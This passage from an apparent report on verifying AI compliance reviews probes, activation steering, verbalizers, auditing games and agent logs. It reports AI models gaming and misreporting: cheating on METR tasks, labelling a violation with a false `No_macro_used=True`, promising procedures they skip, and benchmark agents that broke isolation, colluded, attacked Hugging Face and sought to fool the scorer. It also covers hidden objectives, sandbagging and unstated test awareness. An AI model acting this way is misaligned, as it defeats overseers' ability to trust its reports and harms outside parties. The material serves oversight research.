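| Steering | A direction to strengthen or weaken | The model's behaviour after the change | The behaviour depends on what the direction represents |
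| Gradient-guided search | A forbidden output | Inputs that make it more likely | A violation is possible |
| Fine-tuning | A copy of the model and some solved tasks | The copy's new score | The model has an ability it didn't show |

A probe needs only the activations, which some grey-box arrangements include. The other four techniques generally need de facto white-box access.

### Probes

To build a probe for lies, the examiner could collect a few hundred responses in which the agent misled a customer and a few hundred honest ones. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. The examiner records the activations $h$ at one layer for each response and fits a simple classifier to them. In a linear probe, this is a weighted sum:

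$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fitted so that lies score high and honest responses score low. The examiner then sets a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

Researchers often measure a probe's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes on scenarios in which a model strategically concealed something. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that these probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

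A probe with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate when few false positives are allowed. For example, a probe that scores 3% of honest responses above every lie, and the other 97% below every lie, has an AUROC of 0.97. But at any threshold that flags 2% or less of honest responses, it catches no lies.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents under pressure, is a less extreme real case. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it detected 18.9%. Even those false-alarm rates would be high for a bank, because false alarms add up over a long conversation.

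This probe also read the activations of a different model from the one that was deceiving people. The agent was Google's Gemini, and the researchers replayed its transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model instead. This could be useful for monitoring, because it needs no access to Gemini's weights. But the result, much like that of an output classifier, is evidence about what can be inferred from the transcript, not about what Gemini represented internally.

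A probe can also fail on new data, because it learns whatever separates its training examples. In its 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a probe for awareness of being tested, built by comparing prompts that announced a test with prompts that described the same situation without the announcement. Such a probe may learn to recognise the announcement instead. Anthropic found it somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with another measure of that awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar warning by Devbunova that a prompt's format can confound what probes seem to show about awareness of testing. An examiner should therefore check a probe on examples from a different source, in different formats, before relying on its score.

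Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the model represents something. The bank's agent might represent that the customer hasn't confirmed a payment and still make the payment.

### Changing the activations

Activation patching can show whether a model uses the information it represents. The examiner runs the agent on a payment request that the customer has confirmed and records the activations at one layer. The examiner then runs the same request without the confirmation, replacing that layer's activations with the recorded ones. If the agent now pays, the activations at that layer carry the information that the customer confirmed the payment, and the agent acts on it. This evidence is useful for rules that depend on why a system acted.

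If altering an activation doesn't change the output, the examiner may have intervened in the wrong place. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports evidence that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 plans a rhyme before it starts the line. The model seemed to have chosen "rabbit" by the end of the previous line, so the researchers replaced the activation there with one representing "mouse". Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Haiku 3.5, where earlier research had located the right layer.

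Models can also store information in more than one place. If either of two components is enough to make the agent ask for confirmation, disabling them one at a time has no effect, and an examiner could wrongly conclude that neither matters. An examiner could also mistake a component that helps the agent understand English for a safety mechanism, because disabling it might stop the agent asking for confirmation.

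Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The examiner usually gets $v$ by subtracting the activations for one kind of prompt from those for another. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens whatever the direction represents and a negative one weakens it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 from "rabbit" towards "mouse" instead of replacing the activation, they got the rhyme they wanted about half the time.

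They also used steering to investigate why the model broke an instruction. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then steered its activations at a single point in the prompt to represent a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than when they steered in a random direction. This is fairly good evidence that the reward influenced the answer, even though the model never mentioned it. However, the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the interface that Anthropic's customers use. An outside examiner without special access could not have checked the finding.

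### Models that suspect a test without saying so

A model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. To measure this in Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original activation from the description alone. Training makes the expected error as small as possible:

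$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(AV(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $AV(h)$ is its description and $AR(AV(h))$ is the reconstruction from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call $AV$ and $AR$ together a natural language autoencoder. In the versions they tested, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and many contain errors. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Readers can find such a mistake by checking the input, but they can't check a description of the model's suspicions that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring words.

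Anthropic applied the verbalizer at the start of Mythos Preview's turns in simulated conversations, after removing conversations that openly mentioned testing. It found no awareness of being tested in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%. If all the ambiguous turns showed awareness, the total would be 17.0%. Apollo Research divides the 7.6% into 6.5% unstated and 0.8% stated, which leaves 0.3% where both methods found awareness. A tester who read only the model's words would have missed most of the awareness that Anthropic detected.

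In one of these conversations, the model was working for a fictional credit union when a customer asked to add a beneficiary and hinted at suicide. The model offered crisis resources and wrote about the customer as a person in distress, but the verbalizer described the situation as a safety test. A bank's compliance test could easily look like this, and someone reading the transcript would have had no reason to doubt the result.

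As a control, Anthropic ran the method on about 2,700 turns from its staff's real coding sessions and found unstated awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%, so the method doesn't flag awareness everywhere. But ordinary coding is less dramatic than the simulated conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

Another test checked whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. Anthropic reports that the verbalizer's descriptions showed awareness of testing in 16% of transcripts, although the model never mentioned it. This is more than twice the figure for Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is that much more suspicious, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a whole transcript as aware if any of 50 randomly chosen points in it showed awareness.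 If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by accident. The method flagged two of 50 real coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests.

Since nobody can observe what the model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. The measure was higher in most tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in every test. These results support using the measure to compare two versions of a test, but the researchers warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model had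 stated openly, apparently because few of the 50 points fell near the statement.

Researchers could check a detector better on a model if they already knew when it believed it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that inserts a meaningless marker into its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, but never mentions the test in words. The marker shows when a detector should raise an alarm. A detector that fails on this model would be hard to defend, though success may not carry over to models that became aware through ordinary training.

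Some of Anthropic's scenarios produced unusually high rates of unstated awareness of being tested, but Mythos Preview's scores on them weren't obviously different from its scores elsewhere. As with stated awareness, such comparisons can mislead about whether awareness changes behaviour, because the scenarios differ in other ways. Anthropic therefore also steered an early version of the model away from three directions, which represented being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed.

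Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model helped users with more harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Steering in random directions had smaller or insignificant effects, so general disruption from steering doesn't fully explain the increase.

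These results suggest that the ordinary tests made Mythos Preview look somewhat better than it was. But the directions may also represent general caution, and a less cautious model would help with more harmful requests whether or not it suspected a test. Researchers could check this by applying the same steering to realistic conversations where the model shows no awareness of being tested. If harmful help increased just as much there, suppressed awareness would be a poor explanation for the increase.

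This matters for outside evaluators, who usually can't steer the models they test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Apollo Research wants companies that steer models in their own tests to let outside evaluators do the same. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, a later model, still showed significant awareness of being tested and didn't always state it.

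The verbalizer can also provide evidence about intent. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros (small automated scripts). It used them anyway and added an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to misleading an automated check. An examiner could find the violation without these descriptions, since the macros were in the script. The descriptions suggest that the false label was deliberate, but Anthropic didn't test whether this hidden reasoning caused the model to write it.

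### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

Before verbalizers, many researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, which break each activation into a few features from a large learned dictionary. A feature might correspond to chocolate in recipes or to criticism of governments. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) described sparse autoencoders as probably among the most promising techniques for outside evaluators.

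In the same month, researchers at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and announced that they were giving the method lower priority. Seth and Sankarapu list several later studies that also count against it. In some, sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler linear probes, and a study from February 2026 reports that they failed to beat random baselines. Others found that steering with individual features was brittle and that features with automatically generated labels were unreliable for detecting deception.

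A regulator would therefore learn very little if a company showed it that a feature labelled "deception" stayed inactive throughout a test. The feature may respond to something else, or the dictionary may have no feature for the kind of deception in question. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, the verbalizer repeatedly described concern about being graded, but Anthropic found no corresponding feature in its sparse autoencoder and suspected that the dictionary was too small. A regulator should at least ask how the method compares with an ordinary probe and a random baseline on the same examples.

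### Gradient search and fine-tuning

In gradient-guided search, the examiner picks a forbidden output, such as a payment command without confirmation, and uses gradients to calculate which small changes to the prompt would make it more likely. The examiner makes the most promising change and repeats the process. Tlaie and Farrell note that gradients can help an outside evaluator find a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, without seeing the code that trained the model.

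A successful search can be conclusive, because anyone can test the resulting prompt in the ordinary product. Searches that alter the model's internal representations instead of the prompt are weaker evidence about real use, because customers can't make those changes.

An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence. A five-word secret phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possibilities. If each correct word makes the payment slightly more likely, the search can find the phrase one word at a time, in at most 250,000 attempts. But if the model reacts only to the complete phrase, the gradient provides no guidance, so the examiner has to guess.

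Fine-tuning is the most direct response to a model that could score 90 on a hacking test but deliberately scores 60. The examiner trains a copy on some solved problems and tests it on others. If 20 examples raise its score to 90, the model almost certainly had most of the skill already, because 20 examples are too few to teach it. The examiner can check this by training a comparison model known to lack the skill on the same examples. If that model improves only from 60 to 62, the first model didn't learn the skill from the examples.

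Longer training makes the result harder to interpret, since it may teach the model something new. The examples also need to be good, which is hard when the model is better at the task than the people writing them. If the score stays at 60, that is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill than one low score was, though the training may have failed for some other reason. Apollo Research thinks the minimum access evaluators need includes fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safety mitigations.

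Fine-tuning shows what a model can do, not what it tends to do. If a fine-tuned copy learns to skip the confirmation step, that is no evidence that the original would skip it.

### Auditing games

All these techniques are easier to evaluate when somebody knows the right answer. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden fault into a model and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model on invented research that described 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases in its answers and to conceal this.

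Three of the four teams in the auditing game found the hidden objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the one team without the data failed. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for interpretability tools, but it is at least as good evidence for the value of access to training data. Because only one team lacked the data, the result can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data.

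A follow-up by Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one trained on data without the invented research. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the game with natural language autoencoders. Agents equipped with them sometimes found the cause of the misbehaviour without any training data. Earlier tools hadn't reliably achieved this, and sparse autoencoders didn't help. A summary by the website Noqta puts the success rate at 12% to 15%, compared with under 3% for the baselines. This is an improvement, but even at 15%, an agent would miss the hidden objective in about six of every seven audits.

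One faulty model is a small sample, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour in each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

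| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes internals? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Varied openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | No | 51.6% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Varied fragments of plain text to complete | No | 58.0% |

The best tools used another AI model to generate many varied prompts and gave the investigator all the responses, without examining the internals of the model being tested. Steering models towards honesty worsened the investigator's results, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time on them.

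Internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. In one case, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 without it. But on models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator's success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with internal tools than with chat alone.

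These results seriously challenge the view that better compliance evidence has to come from inside the model. They aren't decisive, because the investigator was a fairly weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that often used its tools badly, and because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test activation patching or probes for a specific property. The tools that worked best also need more than an ordinary customer account, since chat products don't usually let customers write the start of the model's answer or switch off the chat format. A regulator should ask for that kind of access before assuming that it needs the weights.

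Other faults may be harder to find from outside. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model, which AuditBench doesn't measure because all its models have a hidden behaviour.

### A pilot for internal evidence

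Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot to test whether evidence from inside a model can meet the standards of a formal assessment. They call a safety claim fragile if independent examiners can't reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence doesn't justify the claim. In the pilot, a company claims that its model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing detailed help with making a biological weapon. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the company submits three kinds of evidence, and an independent body sets a minimum standard for each in advance.

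| Evidence | What it should show | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations predict whether a prompt calls for the claimed behaviour | AUROC of 0.95 on concealment scenarios not used in training |
| Activation patching | Disabling certain components reduces refusals | An effect of 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| Comparison before and after safety training | The probe's direction or the components emerged during that training | Any increase |

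An independent verifier then reproduces each result inside a secure enclave, using the company's published code and a fixed amount of computing, such as one day on a single H100 chip. The company and verifier can agree on stricter standards but not looser ones. The verifier publishes the outcome even if it can't reproduce the results, so a company can't make several official attempts and reveal only the best. The company could still try many probes privately before submitting one.

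The minimum standards should be stricter. The *AgentDecept* probe, with an AUROC of 0.979, would meet a minimum AUROC of 0.95 even though it caught only 18.9% of falsifying runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. A minimum detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate would be more useful. Accepting any increase after safety training is also too lenient, because random variation would produce one about half the time even if the training had no effect.

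The pilot also excludes the hardest claims, because it accepts only those that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as "the model refuses these requests". Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't establish the absence of a hidden objective, but their pilot doesn't accept that claim either, unless somebody can turn it into something testable.

The strongest objection Seth and Sankarapu raise to their own pilot is that it could replace one unreliable assurance with another. A probe may give consistent results without detecting what matters, and disabling a component may have a predictable effect even if that component isn't responsible for safety. A regulator might then trust the result more than a behavioural test because it looks like an explanation. Seth and Sankarapu reply that no single kind of evidence would be decisive and that agreement among three kinds is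 more convincing. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask companies to prove narrower claims.

This reply is reasonable, but the three kinds of evidence are less independent than they look. They come from the same model and the same company, and may use the same prompts. If every prompt about biological weapons has the same format, the probe may detect the format, the patching experiment may find the components that process it, and safety training on similar prompts may have strengthened both.

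Companies could also train models to satisfy the probe. If a company penalises its model whenever a deception probe flags it, the model can improve its score by lying less or by lying in a way that the probe doesn't detect. Seth and Sankarapu warn of this kind of gaming, while Apollo Research argues that activations are harder to suppress through training than outputs are. Neither cites an experiment that settles the question. The AuditBench models give reason for concern, because training them not to confess made internal tools less useful, although nobody had trained them against those tools. A verifier could reduce the risk by keeping some probes secret from the company.

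Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible in secure enclaves for models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They describe full patching on leading models with more than 405 billion weights as aspirational. Comparing a model with its version from before safety training also requires access to that earlier version, which companies may be reluctant to share.

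### Absence claims

Internal evidence can distinguish two systems that behave identically in every test, because their activations may differ. This is possible even where Santos-Grueiro's theorem rules out telling them apart from the test results. In the earlier example, 100 clean tests with a shared giveaway left a 9.1% chance that the bank's agent was concealing something.

Suppose the examiner has a probe that catches 80% of models with planted hidden objectives and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If it doesn't flag the bank's agent, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability of concealment falls from 9.1% to 2.1%. Three equally good methods that all found nothing would reduce it to about 0.1% if their errors were independent, but only to 2.1% if they all made the same errors.

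The 80% comes from planted objectives, which may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a limitation of their models, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces. If the probe detects only 20% of the objectives that emerge this way in ordinary training, the probability falls to 7.8%.

Whether an examiner finds a problem can also depend on which layer they examine. In the replay of the game by Marks and colleagues, natural language autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the hidden objective. Those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described individual biases but never the idea that connected them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a model may be unable to put some information, such as the trigger for a backdoor, into words, and that linear methods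 may miss information stored in more complicated ways.

Internal evidence can make a hidden objective less likely but can't establish that there isn't one. A company could defend the narrower claim that certain methods found no hidden objective in its model. It could also report the methods' error rates, for example that they found 80% of the objectives planted in similar models and wrongly flagged 5% of the models that had none. A regulator can check that claim and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

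Internal evidence can also show an examiner where to look for a violation. If the activations for large transfers differ from those for small ones, the examiner can send the bank's agent a simulated request for £2 million. If the agent pays without asking, that is evidence of a violation however the activations are interpreted.

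## Records of what agents did and how they reasoned

If the bank's agent has sent £2 million to a stranger, the regulator needs a record of what happened that day to determine whether the customer confirmed the payment, because no test of the model can establish that.

| What the bank records | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including instructions and any documents the agent read | Did the customer ask for the payment, or did a line of text in a forged invoice? |
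| Tool calls and their results | What did the agent tell the payment system to do? |
| Permissions in force at that moment | Could the agent make transfers of this size? |
| Actions, as the payment system recorded them | Did the money leave the account? |
| Messages between agents | Did another agent claim that the customer had confirmed? |
| Chain of thought | Did the agent notice that the confirmation was missing? |
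| Version of the model, its instructions and its filters | Would the agent now in use do the same? |

A final score leaves out nearly all of this. Suppose the bank tests its agent on 100 unpaid bills, and the agent gets 90 of them paid but skips the confirmation step for 20 of those. The agent's score is 90% if the bank counts the 20 as successes, 70% if it counts them as failures, and 87.5% if it leaves them out. A regulator who received only one of these figures couldn't tell that the agent had committed 20 violations.

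### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 this problem affected one of the most widely quoted measures of AI capability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. The model cheated repeatedly. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

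| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 on the lowest figure. The interval in the middle row is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

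METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. None is obviously the right one for a capability claim, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR instead relied on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. It judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places Sol below the less severe "High" level.

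The same runs are much better evidence about whether Sol follows rules. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It warns that the rate can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so a record that omits these is hard to interpret.

### Can the log answer the question?

A company can keep enormous logs and still be unable to tell whether its agent broke a rule. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a criterion for when a record is adequate. Let $D$ be a yes-or-no finding about particular events, such as "the customer confirmed this payment", and let $E$ be the record. $E$ is adequate for $D$ only if a single procedure $f$, applied to $E$, gives the correct answer in every case $D$ covers.

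Janssen argues that, for this, the record must connect the events to the legal category in question and contain the relation between events on which the answer depends. Suppose the bank's log records that a message arrived at 10:02 and that the agent made a permitted transfer of £400 at 10:03. The regulator can't tell whether the message counts as a confirmation. Even if the log labels it as one, the regulator still needs to know whether it was for this payee and this amount.

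The same gap appears in Janssen's other examples. A log may show that an agent sent data, but not whether the data was protected or left the company. To find out whether a person could have intervened, an investigator needs to know who had the authority to stop the agent and how long they had to do it. If the agent was acting on delegated authority, the record has to show that nobody had revoked that authority by the time the agent acted.

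The hardest example involves two agents at one firm. The first may read confidential documents about a deal, and the second may send messages to the trading desk. Each action is permitted, but the firm has broken the rules if information from the documents reached the traders. If the firm labels everything derived from the documents and keeps the labels attached, one log is enough to check whether this happened. A stricter rule might require the second agent's messages to be the same whatever the documents contain. Checking this requires comparing runs with different documents, so an ordinary log of one run isn't enough.

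Companies often promise tamper-evident logs, which use cryptography to reveal any later change. Such a log can prove that nobody has altered an entry, but it can't supply details the entry left out, such as the payee. Janssen applies this point to the EU's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, Article 14 requires that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to monitor them and keep logs. A bare log might satisfy part of Article 12 and still be useless as evidence that anyone could have intervened. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act prescribes a particular log format.

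The criterion is nearly true by definition, because the examples assume logs that lack the necessary facts. Real logs may contain them. Janssen plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts, one with plain logs, one with logs that also show where information came from, and one with the full record. If the first panel does as well as the third, the criterion is either wrong or trivial. There are no results yet. The criterion also doesn't cover statistical questions such as fairness, and a record that meets it may still be false or incomplete.

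Its main use is probably as a check before anything goes wrong. The bank could write down the question behind each rule and ask somebody to answer it from yesterday's log. If they can't, the bank can fix the log before a dispute arises.

Janssen also argues against relying on one-off audits, using the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Under this law, a regulator, meaning anything that keeps a quantity within limits, needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A thermostat that can only turn on the heating can't keep a room cool in a heatwave. Similarly, an audit that happens once can't respond to the new ways an agent later chooses to do its tasks. Janssen calls this an application of the law and not a proof, which seems right, because the law doesn't determine how much monitoring an agent needs. A very simple control can sometimes be enough.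 The bank's payment check, for example, can only refuse a payment, but it works however the agent arrived at that payment.

### Agents that promise to follow a procedure

Some rules govern how work is done as well as its result. An auditor might tell an AI assistant to open 50 files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then makes a single call that summarises all 50. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, measures the difference between what models say and what they do:

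$$\text{gap} = \text{share of sessions with a promise to comply} - \text{share in which the tool log shows compliance}$$

Shin ran 2,031 sessions, mostly with six models that are now old. In the default condition, no model read the files individually in any of 60 sessions, although Claude Sonnet 4 promised to do so ten times out of ten.

The main result is weaker than it sounds, because Shin gives the default wording as "check these files". When the prompt explicitly ruled out reading the files in a batch, four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o still never complied, and Llama 3.3 complied 10% of the time. In a separate experiment, removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to about 75%.

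The other tasks are more worrying for a regulator. Models told to find and mask personal data before analysing a document did so in the right order only 4% of the time, although they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. They complied 97% of the time when told to record a reason for each decision. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards text people like, which includes written reasons but not the unseen work of masking. This fits the results, but Shin didn't test it by comparing models trained with different rewards.

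Shin also asked nine people without special expertise to judge sessions from the text alone. The majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. AI judges were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. Scoring from the tool logs was at least 95% accurate.

To explain this, Shin uses the data processing inequality. If $B$ is what the model did, $Y$ is what it wrote and $f$ is any way of analysing the text, then

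$$I(B; f(Y)) \le I(B; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. No analysis can extract more information about the model's conduct than the text contains. If a model writes the same thing whether or not it complied, then a cleverer reader is no help. The inequality doesn't show that text is always uninformative, and Shin's stronger conclusion, that text alone can't reveal the gap, assumes that whatever behaviour the text fails to predict is independent of it. But the practical advice is sound. A bank shouldn't accept its agent's statement that a customer confirmed a payment when it could keep the customer's message.

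### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face produced the most detailed public account so far of what investigators can learn from agents' records. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cyber security benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

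OpenAI published a separate report based on its own infrastructure and records. It also let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited chains of thought. They could question OpenAI's researchers and ask for more data, but they couldn't search its systems themselves. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model, so the visitors couldn't query it.

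METR concluded from these records that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Someone who knew only that they had broken into a site full of datasets might reasonably have guessed that they were after the answers. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 sought to learn how the scorer worked, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 sought to help other agents. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

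Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without exploiting anything, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have submitted the flag, received full marks and been recorded as successful. The elaborate effort that followed makes sense only to someone who has read the agents' reasoning and knows about this mistaken belief.

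Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, sometimes after other agents had pressed them to. A table of results would not distinguish any resulting failures from ordinary ones. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. To establish this, investigators needed the messages as well as the transcripts, because they had to trace instructions from the sender through several other agents to the one that carried them out.

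Outside testing would probably have missed all of this. Outsiders had no access to the unreleased model, and even with access, they would probably have tested one agent at a time, with no other agents for it to conspire with. The conditions were also unusual, as many agents ran for days. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way, and METR thinks that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. An hour-long test of one agent on a solvable task would not have reproduced any of this behaviour.

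OpenAI's own records contained earlier signs of the problem. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the company's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Anyone looking for messages between supposedly isolated agents could have found the problem before it reached another company.

OpenAI selected most of the transcripts for the investigation by searching for agents that had used the main message board, a small minority of those running, so the transcripts don't show how a typical agent behaved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigation also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something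 worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover both questions and thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### When to believe a chain of thought

The agents in this incident wrote openly that the attack was outside their task, and joined it anyway. At least 20% of those in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and they often said explicitly that they wanted to fool the scorer. They tried to disguise their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their chains of thought.

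An agent working on a long task uses its written reasoning to keep track of its plan, so a complicated plan is hard to leave out of that reasoning. The text can also influence what the model does. When researchers edited o3's reasoning, its rate of covert actions changed.

But a model can reach a decision in one way and explain it in another. Reed and colleagues warn that a chain of thought need not be true. Some of the studies that Shin reviews found that models' explanations were after-the-fact rationalisations, and one found that elaborate reasoning made errors harder for people to notice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose even numbers because its instructions rewarded them, but it never mentioned the reward. If the bank's agent turned down a loan because of the applicant's postcode, its chain of thought might discuss only income.

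An incriminating chain of thought is therefore much stronger evidence than an innocent one. Suppose 60% of agents that knowingly skip the confirmation step write that they know it is missing, and 1% of agents that skip it by mistake write something that reads the same way. A regulator who starts at even odds and finds such a remark should be about 98% confident that the agent knew. If there is no remark, the probability falls only from 50% to 29%.

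In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor. If only 20% of agents that knowingly broke the rule said so in a form that a reader would recognise, finding such a remark would still make the regulator 95% confident that the agent knowingly broke the rule. But finding none would leave that probability at 45%, barely below the regulator's starting estimate. So a company that relies on clean chains of thought to show good intent has a weaker case with Astra than with a more legible model.

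The remarks can also be hard to interpret. The agents at OpenAI wrote in a compressed style, and METR was sometimes unsure what part of an extract meant. A regulator should ask for the original text alongside any summary.

Training can also make a chain of thought less useful because, as with deception probes, a model may respond to penalties by hiding its misconduct instead of stopping it. METR considers OpenAI's restraint in applying such penalties good practice. METR is also reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed, since this suggests OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too.

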